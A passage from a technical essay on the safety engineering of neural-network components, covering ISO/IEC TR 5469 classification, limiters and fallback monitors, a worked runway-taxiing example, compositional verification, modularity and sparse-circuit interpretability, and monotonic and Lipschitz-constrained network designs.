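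The regulators' advice on architecture covers boundaries, monitoring and modules. A boundary is a limit that a conventional component places on the network's inputs or outputs. For example, a network might set a pump's speed to save electricity, when any speed from 60% to 100% cools the equipment adequately. If a programmed limiter forces every command into that range, the network can waste electricity but cannot overheat the equipment. The safety claim then depends on the limiter and the pump.

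Monitoring should cover both the network and the physical plant, and good boundaries reduce the monitoring needed. Dividing the AI system into modules, each with a defined function, helps engineers trace a fault and stop it from spreading. It also makes reuse tempting, but the regulators caution against assuming that a neural network that detects fires from camera images in an auxiliary building will work equally well in a room of safety equipment, where conditions differ from those in its training data.

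### Classes of technology and levels of use

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. When ISO/IEC published their technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024, the mature standards in this field did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report offers an example of a scheme for deciding what existing standards can cover. One part of the scheme concerns how the system uses the technology:

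| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but cannot make its decisions, for instance because it only diagnoses faults |
| B1 | Helps engineers to develop a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps engineers to develop the system, with no automated decision-making |
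| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation and control |

The turbine network fits Level C because ISO/IEC's examples for that level include a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

The other part of the scheme classifies the technology itself. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are insufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the software library that multiplies a network's weights may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

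ISO/IEC then combine the levels with the classes. At Levels A1 to C, they know of no adequate set of properties and methods for Class III technology. At Level D, the existing standards suffice for every class, and the network may continue to learn in service, which is not allowed at Levels A1 to C. A team that cannot analyse its network well enough can therefore either improve the network or redesign the surrounding system so that the network no longer affects the safety function. The scheme's weak point is the line between Class II and Class III, which depends on whether an assessor finds the additional methods convincing.

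### Comparing the designs

ISO/IEC consider it better to design an architecture that tolerates failures than to rely only on improving the AI. They describe three basic arrangements: a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects danger, a supervisor that keeps the network's actions within safe limits, and several networks whose outputs another component compares or combines.

Simple limits may have to be so tight that the system behaves much like the limiter alone, which removes the reason for using a network. They also work poorly for moving equipment, because a steering angle that is safe in the middle of a road is dangerous at its edge. Control engineers can use *barrier functions* to calculate limits that depend on the equipment's current state. A barrier function marks out a set of states that the system can always avoid leaving. These sets usually exclude some safe states,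 and the method does not steer the system back towards safer ones.

A monitor that switches to a backup must do so early enough for the backup to reach a safe state, because heavy or fast-moving equipment takes time to respond. The monitor may itself be a neural network, but the engineers must then justify treating it as independent of the network it checks. Redundant networks are useful only if they really differ, and ISO/IEC suggest using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware.

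The table compares these arrangements with the other main designs. Its second column refers to the three ways learned components differ from programmed ones: they are hard to analyse, vary between training runs, and respond unpredictably to unusual inputs. A design "contains" a difference if the system can stay safe despite it.

| Design | Differences it contains | What it assumes | What it costs |
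|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks each output before use | All three, for errors the person can recognise | Enough time, independent information and sustained attention | Delay and staff time |
| A programmed limiter on outputs | All three, if every permitted output is safe | Engineers can define the safe range, and sensors report the system's state correctly | Lost performance where the limits are tight |
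| A monitor for unusual inputs | Unusual inputs | Dangerous inputs look unusual to the monitor, and a safe response exists | False alarms, missed cases and one more component to test |
| A monitor of the system's state, with a fallback controller | All three, if the danger becomes visible in time | The fallback can still reach a safe state and does not share the network's faults | A second controller to build and verify, and unnecessary takeovers |
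| Several diverse networks with a vote | Variability, and some unusual inputs | The networks rarely make the same error together | More data, training and computing |
| Separate modules with contracts | Analysability | The task divides cleanly, and engineers can write down what each module guarantees | Work on interfaces, and possibly some accuracy |
| Limits built into the network's structure | All three, but only for the property built in | Engineers can express the property mathematically | Less freedom for the network to fit the data |
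| Formal verification after training | Analysability, and unusual inputs within the set the proof covers | A precise specification and a network small enough for the proof | Computing time, and a new proof after every retraining |

None of the designs in the table protects against a harm that the engineers failed to identify. They work well together; for example, a limiter can keep the system in states from which a fallback controller can recover.

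### A camera network that guides an aircraft along a runway

A small unmanned aircraft, for example, might taxi at 10 m/s along a runway 45 m wide, with a neural network that uses camera images to help it follow the centre line. All figures are illustrative. The main harm is a wheel leaving the pavement. The wheels are 3 m to either side of the aircraft's middle, so this happens when the aircraft is more than 19.5 m off the line. The engineers should also list a collision with a vehicle on the runway and an emergency stop in front of a landing aircraft.

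Satellite navigation and a surveyed map would be simpler than a network. But if the satellite position can be wrong by up to 2 m and the operator wants the aircraft within 0.5 m of the line, a network is useful, though only for keeping the aircraft that close to the line. The satellite receiver is accurate enough to keep it away from the edge.

The engineers could let the network command the nose wheel directly. More cautiously, they could let it estimate only the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the runway, and leave the steering to a programmed controller. The application still belongs in region 4, because at an angle of 20° the aircraft would move from the line to the edge in under 6 seconds, too fast for a remote operator to check every estimate.

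The safety claim can instead rest on two programmed components that do not use the camera. A limiter, with its own heading sensor, keeps the aircraft within 5° of the runway's direction. A monitor reads the satellite position and applies the brakes if the aircraft strays too far or the signal drops out. With a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the distance travelled before the aircraft stops is

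$$d = v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 1 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 2} = 35 \text{ m}.$$

At 5°, the aircraft drifts $35 \times \sin 5° \approx 3.1$ m sideways over that distance. Subtracting this drift and the 2 m of possible position error from 19.5 m leaves about 14.4 m, so the monitor must brake by the time the measured offset reaches that value. The calculation assumes that the aircraft holds its heading while it brakes, and it must use the lowest deceleration the engineers expect, such as on a wet runway.

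The same design fails at 30 m/s. The stopping distance grows to 255 m and the sideways drift to 22 m, which is more than the distance from the line to the edge. Reducing the permitted angle to 1° would cut the drift to about 4.5 m but leave the controller little room to correct an offset or cope with a crosswind. So the engineers should either restrict the network to taxiing or, for take-off and landing, find a better fallback than braking.

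Without the limiter and monitor, the network would be at Level A1 of the ISO/IEC scheme. With them, the engineers can argue for Level C, since the network's errors make emergency stops more frequent but do not disable the monitor. Level D would be too generous because of those extra stops. Retraining the network may change how often the aircraft stops, but it does not change the braking calculation. If snow hides the centre line and the network follows the edge of a ploughed strip instead, the monitor still stops the aircraft before it leaves the pavement. The monitor does not prevent a collision with a maintenance vehicle parked 8 m from the line, which needs a separate safeguard.

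### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Much of the standards material specific to learned components is still in draft. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the British standards body BSI lists as current, is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not impose requirements. Its planned companion, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, and has a similar entry for Part 2, the guidance. The Serbian standards body lists the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

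In December 2024, ISO published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles (ISO, 2024).

In aviation, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and assuring aeronautical equipment that uses machine learning. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027.

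In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA opened the rulemaking task described in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, and it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The consultation was to last three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It would not cover a runway system that steers with little or no human intervention, which would be at Level 3. However, EASA's 2024 concept paper includes an automatic taxiing project with Boeing among its use cases.

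NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's summary for the September 2026 conference lists NPA 2025-07 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, but no second proposal. Until binding rules exist, applicants can use the concept paper to prepare for approval, though EASA describes the 2024 issue as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

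## Dividing the task into modules

In the runway example, the camera network only estimates the aircraft's position, and a programmed controller does the steering. Engineers decided where one component ends and the other begins and what information passes between them, so they can test each separately. *Modularity* here is a feature of the system's design, but the word can also describe a single network whose neurons form groups that do separable jobs. Engineers can only encourage such groups to form during training and look for them afterwards. In both cases, engineers hope that a small part will be easier to analyse than a large whole, but they have much better reason to hope so for separate components than for groups of neurons.

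### Proving a system safe one module at a time

Engineers combine the contracts of separate modules by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply it to systems that contain neural networks. In its simplest form, $P$ is the property that the whole system must have, and $A$ is an assumption that module $M_1$ makes about what it receives from module $M_2$. Engineers prove two statements:

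$$M_1 \models (A \Rightarrow P), \qquad M_2 \models A.$$

In words, $M_1$ satisfies $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ ensures that $A$ always holds. The two modules together therefore satisfy $P$, and nobody has to analyse the combined system, which has far more possible states than either module.

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. A detector reports the distance to the obstacle ten times a second, and a planner applies the brakes when the reported distance falls to a threshold $\theta$. The property $P$ is that the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle. The following proof uses illustrative figures.

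1. The engineers write the detector's guarantee, which is also the planner's assumption $A$: the reported distance is never more than 1 m from the true distance.
2. They calculate the stopping distance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², it is $10 \times 0.5 + 10^2/(2 \times 4) = 17.5$ m.
3. They find the worst case that $A$ allows. At the last report above $\theta$, the true distance was more than $\theta - 1$. The vehicle travels 1 m before the next report, so braking begins with more than $\theta - 2$ metres left.
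4. They set $\theta - 2 = 17.5$, which gives a threshold of 19.5 m. The planner is now safe for every error of up to 1 m, even if the error changes from one report to the next.
5. They show that the detector meets its guarantee.

A looser guarantee makes the vehicle less useful. With a 1 m error bound, it stops at most 3 m short of the obstacle. With a 5 m bound, the threshold rises to 23.5 m and the vehicle may stop 11 m short. In return, retraining the detector affects only step 5. If the new detector has an error bound of 1.5 m instead of 1 m, the engineers raise the threshold to 20 m and leave the rest of the planner unchanged.

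In real systems, modules often depend on each other. The detector's guarantee might hold only while the camera is nearly level, but hard braking tips the camera forward, so the detector's guarantee depends on the planner guaranteeing gentle braking. As Păsăreanu and colleagues note, engineers can handle such circular dependencies by induction over time, showing that both guarantees hold at the start and that, if both have held so far, they also hold at the next moment.

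### Writing a contract for a network

Step 5 is the hard one because engineers cannot state the guarantee as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. The guarantee depends on the true distance, but the network receives only pixels.

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose building the contract from smaller statements that a program can prove. They group nearby training inputs that have the same label, treat each group as a region, and use a verification program (explained in a later section) to check that the network gives that label throughout the region. They applied the method to an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Starting from 2,662,704 labelled inputs, they proved 177 regions safe. The network never gives a wrong answer in 125 of these regions, and never gives certain specified wrong answers in the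 other 52. Such a partial guarantee can be enough when only some errors are dangerous. For example, a car can tolerate reading a green light as yellow, but not reading a red light as green.

The contract is then a list of regions, and the system needs a runtime check that detects inputs outside them and takes a safe action. The proofs also depend on the grouping. They show that the network gives the same answer across a region, but it remains a hypothesis that this answer is right everywhere in the region. The hypothesis is plausible when the inputs are five physical quantities such as speed and angle, but harder to defend when they are camera images.

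A contract should also cover the meaning of the data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the interface specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid and how uncertain it is, and that the network be able to report "unknown". Without that option, the detector in the example would output a distance even with mud on its lens. The paper also stresses that writing a contract down does not guarantee that the network meets it.

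*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotic removal of space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that chooses where to grasp an object, then checked them with proofs and with monitors during operation. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware, so a contract that holds between simulated modules needs checking again on the real ones.

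### Guarantees that hold only most of the time

Engineers usually have test results for a camera network but no proof that its error stays within a bound. Suppose that the detector's error stays within 1 m in 99.9% of reports. The safety proof does not apply to an approach to an obstacle if any report during it has a larger error. If an approach involves 20 reports, the chance of this is at most $20 \times 0.001 = 2\%$, whether or not the errors are independent.

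One bad report delays braking by at most a tenth of a second, and the engineers can allow for that by raising the threshold by 1 m. A collision then requires two bad reports in a row, so the 2% figure is not the share of approaches that end in a collision. But consecutive images are so alike that one bad report makes another much more likely, so engineers need to measure how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

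The figure of 99.9% is also an average over all conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, replace this average with a separate guarantee for each *situation*, a combination of conditions such as rain at night. For each situation, they count the network's successes $r$ and failures $s$, and calculate

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}, \qquad E = b + 0.5u.$$

Here $b$ is the belief that the network will succeed, $u$ is the uncertainty due to limited data, and $E$ is the expected success rate. With no data, $u$ is 1 and $E$ is 0.5, which is an adjustable starting assumption. As data accumulate, $u$ shrinks towards 0 and $E$ approaches the observed success rate.

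Herd and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv12, an object detector, using a public collection of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
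| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the combined figure, because only 22 of the 24,650 people in the test appeared in that situation. Engineers could respond by collecting more foggy images or by excluding fog from the operating domain. They should not give the planner 0.250 as a guarantee, since it is an expected value, not a bound. The usual exact calculation for 5 successes in 22 independent trials gives a 95% lower bound of about 9%. Even that may be too optimistic, because several of the people may have appeared in the same image.

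CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall guarantee, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, this gives the same expected rate as simple pooling, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for the situations with little data. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation between the possible situations by probability. If fog has a probability of 0.8, for example, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog record. Mistakes in recognising the situation matter most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues moved clear-day results into the fog record, the expected rate for fog rose visibly even at low levels of mixing.

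The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most with little or no data. CUBICS also counts missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing a close one, assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and gives old results as much weight as new ones. It cannot cover conditions that the engineers did not think of. The experiments involved a single component, and Herd and colleagues leave connecting a detector's contract to a planner's for future work. CUBICS has therefore not been shown to carry out the whole two-module proof with statistical guarantees.

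### Learned modules that adapt to each other

Engineers often favour modules because they can repair one without disturbing the others. This isn't possible when a learned module has adapted to the errors of the module that supplies its input. If a detector consistently reports distances 2 m too short, a planner trained on its output may learn to add 2 m. Correcting the detector then makes the planner brake 2 m too late.

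Retraining the planner as well does not always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. A depth network estimates each point's *disparity*, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right images. A programmed component then divides a constant by the disparity to get the depth, and two other networks use the result to detect cars and pedestrians.

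The researchers improved the depth network by training it to minimise errors in disparity instead of errors in depth, which cut its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two detector designs and scored each in two ways on cars and pedestrians. Seven of the eight results got worse. Car detection lost about 1 point out of 100 on each measure. On pedestrians, one detector lost about 7 points, while the other lost 2 points on one measure and stayed level on the other.

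The loss for cars probably comes from the way disparity relates to depth. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 10 m, and an error of one pixel changes the depth by about 0.3 m. At 10 pixels the depth is 40 m, and an error of one pixel can change it by more than 4 m. The new depth network had a better average score because it was more accurate for points within 20 m, but it was less accurate for points further away, where most of the cars were.

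Pedestrian detection had a different problem. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new depth estimates were better, but the training data included distant ones, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new depth network improved all four results. The published tables do not show how much results varied between training runs, so chance could explain some of the 1-point losses for cars, though it is less likely to explain a 7-point loss.

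Two modules that feed a third can also depend on each other. If their errors tend to cancel, correcting one can leave the third module with less useful information. The same can happen if an improved module starts to produce the same outputs as the other, because the second output then adds no information.

These results show that modules isolate faults only when the next module can tolerate the errors it receives. In the braking example, the planner's proof covers every error of up to 1 m, so engineers can install any detector that meets this bound. A learned module has no such proof and has trained only on the errors that the module before it happened to make. The contract must also specify what the next module needs. Both depth networks would have met a contract that required an average disparity error below 1.3, but a separate limit on depth error beyond 20 m could have exposed the problem.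 Wu and colleagues suggest constraining the form of each module's outputs and training modules to tolerate changes in their inputs. Engineers still have to test the complete system after changing a learned module.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

An *end-to-end* driving system uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path or a steering command. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the driving itself. A modular system instead has separate components for finding objects (perception), predicting how they will move, planning a path, and controlling the car.

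Supporters of end-to-end training argue that interfaces discard information. A detector that reports a pedestrian as a box at a position leaves out that the person is looking at a phone. They also argue that training modules separately optimizes them for the wrong goals. The depth experiment supports this, because a better depth score led to worse detection. Joint training would have used detection errors to adjust the depth network too.

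Supporters of modular systems reply that engineers can check them. Zheng and colleagues point out that requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects and their positions, not pixels, so engineers need an explicit description of the scene to state and test them. Modules also help engineers find the cause of an error. When Wu and colleagues replaced one car detector's estimated depths with true ones, its score rose from 39.9 to 68.1, which identified depth estimation as a major weakness. A network that goes directly from images to steering may have no depth output to replace.

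Some designs combine the two approaches by keeping outputs such as object positions but training all the parts together. This can correct mismatched goals, though Wu and colleagues warn that several tasks may pull a shared module in conflicting directions. Joint training also makes it easier for the parts to adapt to each other, so a "depth" output may stop measuring depth and instead encode whatever helps the later parts, unless training continues to penalise wrong depths.

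None of this establishes which design crashes less often. The published arguments are much stronger on what engineers can inspect than on crash rates. A fair comparison of crash rates would need the same sensors, roads and conditions, and a great deal of driving. If one design crashed once per million kilometres and the other twice, each would have to drive more than 20 million kilometres to give about an 80% chance of telling the difference from luck, and the count would start again whenever a design was retrained.

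A modular system is easier to justify before it enters service because developers can gather evidence about each part. An end-to-end network can still drive within a programmed limit or under a separate monitor, but the safety claim then depends almost entirely on that limit or monitor.

### Modules inside one network

Researchers have tried to get similar benefits within a single network. One approach treats neurons as points and weights as connections between them, then looks for groups with strong internal connections and weak connections to each other. A common measure is the *n-cut*, which is lower when the groups are clearer. It is the sum, over all groups, of the strength of the connections leaving the group divided by the total strength of the connections attached to it. If two groups each have connections of total strength 10, of which 1 crosses between them, the n-cut is $1/10 +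 1/10 = 0.2$.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports this test on small image classifiers after *pruning*, which removes weak connections. The researchers divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled at random. The trained network often had clearer groups than every shuffled copy, but the paper calls the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to encourage groups by rewarding them during training or by starting from weights that already form them. In simple layered networks, these methods produced clearer groups with little loss of accuracy.

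A related method in *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. It also swaps neurons during training to shorten connections, so that groups of neurons can become visible in a drawing of the network.

The most detailed results come from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Most experiments used models with eight layers and an internal width of 2,048 values.

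They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of neurons and connections that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At equal overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models, which keep all their weights. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text.

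By studying another circuit, the researchers found a failure that ordinary testing might have missed. The model estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over all the earlier text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the signal, and showed that the complete model then chose the wrong closing bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Increasing sparsity without enlarging the model makes its predictions worse, and the researchers have not been able to keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. Changing the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark shifted the dense model's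 answer as intended, but they call these results preliminary.

### Whether the parts do what their labels say

When researchers call a neuron a "quote detector", they are stating a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits and found that the circuits still did their tasks with everything else frozen, and that the models did much worse with the circuits frozen instead. They also spent about a day examining each of three circuits by hand, but they chose these three because they looked simple.

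Freezing the rest of the network at average values changes how it works, so a small circuit might produce the right answer in a way that the complete network does not. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues say that their test is imperfect and that full confidence needs a stricter one.

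Labels for individual weights present a similar difficulty. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned. A rule that applies almost everywhere would pass this test too easily, so they also did the reverse.

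In the sparse model from OpenAI's work, 37% of the non-zero weights passed on the text used to write the rules, compared with 12% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. When the researchers required reliable results on ten new samples of text, the shares fell to 15% and 0.4%. A second sparse model scored 9.6%, and its dense counterpart 1.5%. Sparse training therefore makes more weights understandable, but many labels that look convincing at first fail on new text. A successful rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

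A programmed planner that receives only a single number from a detector cannot depend on anything else inside the detector. Groups of neurons have no such barrier, because a few unnoticed connections can carry information between them. Engineers can use the labels to look for failures, as with the long lists, but they cannot yet leave the unlabelled part of a network out of the safety argument.

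## Building limits into the network's structure

Engineers can design a network's structure so that the network has a certain property whatever its weights are. A label on a neuron may be false after the next training run, but retraining or changing the seed can't remove a property built in this way. The property holds on unusual inputs as well as familiar ones. The drawback is that training can't produce a function without the property, even if that function would fit the data better.

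### Rules inside a network

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that industry mostly limited networks in safety-critical systems to giving advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. They proposed four criteria for calling a network acceptably safe in a specified function:

1. The network's function matches the intended one, or a part of it whose hazards engineers have dealt with.
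2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil answers that were valid before.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside a specified set.
4. It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

Kurd and Kelly argued that good test scores alone cannot show that a network performs its intended function, and that engineers also need to analyse how it works inside. To allow this analysis, they favoured a hybrid network that holds its knowledge as symbolic rules. Experts write down what they know as if-then rules, and a program converts the rules into neurons and weights. Training then adjusts the weights and may add neurons. Another program extracts the revised rules, and safety analysts check them for hazards, correct them and put them back into the network. A last round of training may change values only within fixed bounds.

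A neuron can represent the rule "if the temperature is high and the flow is low, raise the alarm" as $\max(0, h + l - 1)$, where $h$ is 1 if the temperature is high, $l$ is 1 if the flow is low, and each is otherwise 0. The output is 1 only when both conditions hold. If training changes the weights on $h$ and $l$ from 1 to 1.3 and 0.7, high temperature alone produces an output of 0.3, and an analyst can see that the rule has changed.

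The proposal suits named inputs such as temperature and flow, but nobody can write useful if-then rules about single pixels. Kurd and Kelly presented the criteria as preliminary and did not test them on a working system. They also warned that limiting a network enough to support a safety argument could reduce its performance too much. Later designs guarantee narrower properties, and researchers have measured some of the resulting loss of performance.

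### Outputs that never fall when an input rises

A network that estimates a vehicle's stopping distance should never give a shorter distance for a higher speed. A *monotonic* network guarantees this because its weights are all zero or more. A neuron's sum therefore cannot fall when one of its inputs rises, and neither can its output after a non-decreasing function such as ReLU. The same holds for each layer, and so for the whole network. If an input should lower the output, as better road grip should, engineers reverse its sign first. The toy network has negative weights, so it lacks this guarantee, and near (2, 1) its output falls by 2.5 for each unit that the second input rises.

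To keep a weight positive during training, engineers can let gradient descent adjust an unrestricted number $v$ and use $\ln(1 + e^v)$ as the weight. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces sign-constrained weights back to Archer and Wang in 1993. Engineers can pass any inputs that don't need the monotonicity constraint through an ordinary network and feed the results into the monotonic one.

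Non-negative weights in a ReLU network rule out more functions than engineers intend. ReLU's slope never decreases, going only from 0 to 1, and adding or stacking ReLUs with non-negative weights preserves this property. The network can therefore represent a curve that steepens, such as stopping distance against speed, but not one that levels off, such as the flow through a valve as it opens. Older designs avoided this problem by using S-shaped activation functions, which are harder to train because their slopes are nearly zero at both ends.

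In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) showed that engineers can instead alternate ReLU with its mirror image, $\min(0, x)$. For instance, $1 + \min(0, \max(0, x) - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. They proved that four layers built this way can approximate any monotonic function. On five tabular-data tasks with 7 to 280 inputs, their design matched or beat other monotonic methods. It predicted heart disease with 94% accuracy, compared with 75% to 90% for the others. The comparison did not include an unconstrained neural network, so it does not show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

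*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much these constraints reduce predictive performance in gradient boosting, a different technology that adds up many small decision trees. The models predicted which borrowers would default, using five data sets of 1,000 to over a million records. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by between roughly nothing and 2.9%, so an AUC of 0.80 would fall to 0.777 at worst. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large data sets, and larger on small data sets with constraints on many inputs. Neural networks may behave differently, but the result is evidence against a large loss from correct constraints on tabular data.

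Monotonicity also makes a network much easier to check. If ten inputs each lie in a known range, a monotonic function is highest when every input is at its upper limit, so one evaluation gives the maximum, whereas an ordinary function may reach its maximum anywhere in those ranges. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this property to prove that a physical system stays safe. They train a monotonic network as a *barrier certificate*, a function that is low at every starting state, high at every unsafe state, and unable to cross from low to high as the system runs. The system must also be monotonic, as when more cars on a road now never lead to fewer cars later. Any state above an unsafe one must also be unsafe.

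Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs then grows in proportion to the number of state variables instead of exponentially. Alavi and colleagues report certificates for an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Both systems are far larger than the tabular tasks, but the neural network only certifies a system and does not perceive or control anything. The proof also holds only if the simulator is accurate and the engineers are right that the system is monotonic.

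Constraining only part of a network gives no guarantee for the whole. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) made only some layers monotonic in T5-small, a language model with about 60 million weights. The success rate of attacks designed to spoil its summaries fell from about 69% to 19%, with a slight loss of quality on ordinary text. This experimental result is useful, but without a proof, a new attack might succeed more often.

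### Limiting how fast the output can change

A *Lipschitz bound* limits how much a change in the input can change the output. A network $F$ has the bound $L$ if

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L \, \|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs, where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight table $W$, written $\|W\|$, is the largest factor by which the table can stretch the difference between two inputs. Offsets cancel out of such differences, and ReLU never increases them. A difference can therefore grow by at most $\|W^{(1)}\|$ in the first layer, then by at most $\|W^{(2)}\|$ in the next, and so on, which gives

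$$L \le \|W^{(1)}\| \times \|W^{(2)}\| \times \dots \times \|W^{(K)}\|.$$

In the toy network, the norms are about 1.118 and 2.236, and their product is 2.5. The output at (2, 1) is 0.5, and the valve closes when the output reaches 0, so no input change shorter than 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 can close the valve. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which raising the second input from 1 to just over 1.2 closed it.

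The product is rarely so exact. Suppose one layer triples horizontal differences and cuts vertical ones to a third, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every difference unchanged, so the true bound is 1, but the product is 9. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), describes the product for an ordinary trained network as typically far too pessimistic to be useful. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a norm of at most 1. Many use *orthogonal* weight tables, which rotate or reflect differences without stretching or shrinking them, so the product stays close to the true bound. Some methods only penalise departures from orthogonality during training. The norms then end up close to the limit but aren't guaranteed to meet it, so engineers must calculate them after training.

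For a classifier, the bound gives a *certified radius*, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. The derivation has four steps.

1. Let $m$ be the margin, the difference between the highest score and the next highest.
2. If the input moves by a distance $\delta$, the list of scores moves by at most $L\delta$.
3. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each moves by $a$, the list moves by $\sqrt{a^2 + a^2} = \sqrt{2}\,a$, so $a$ is at most $L\delta/\sqrt{2}$. The gap shrinks by $2a$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\delta$.
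4. The prediction cannot change while this is less than $m$, so the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.354 if $L$ is 1 and 0.098 if $L$ is 3.6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also gives the theorem for other measures of distance. Engineers can calculate the radius for each input while the network is in use, because the network already produces the scores and $L$ is known in advance.

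A large margin does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten, so the radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on an image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Training has to reward large margins while the structure limits $L$. The bound on $L$ therefore still holds after retraining, but the radius for a particular input can change, since the margin depends on the weights.

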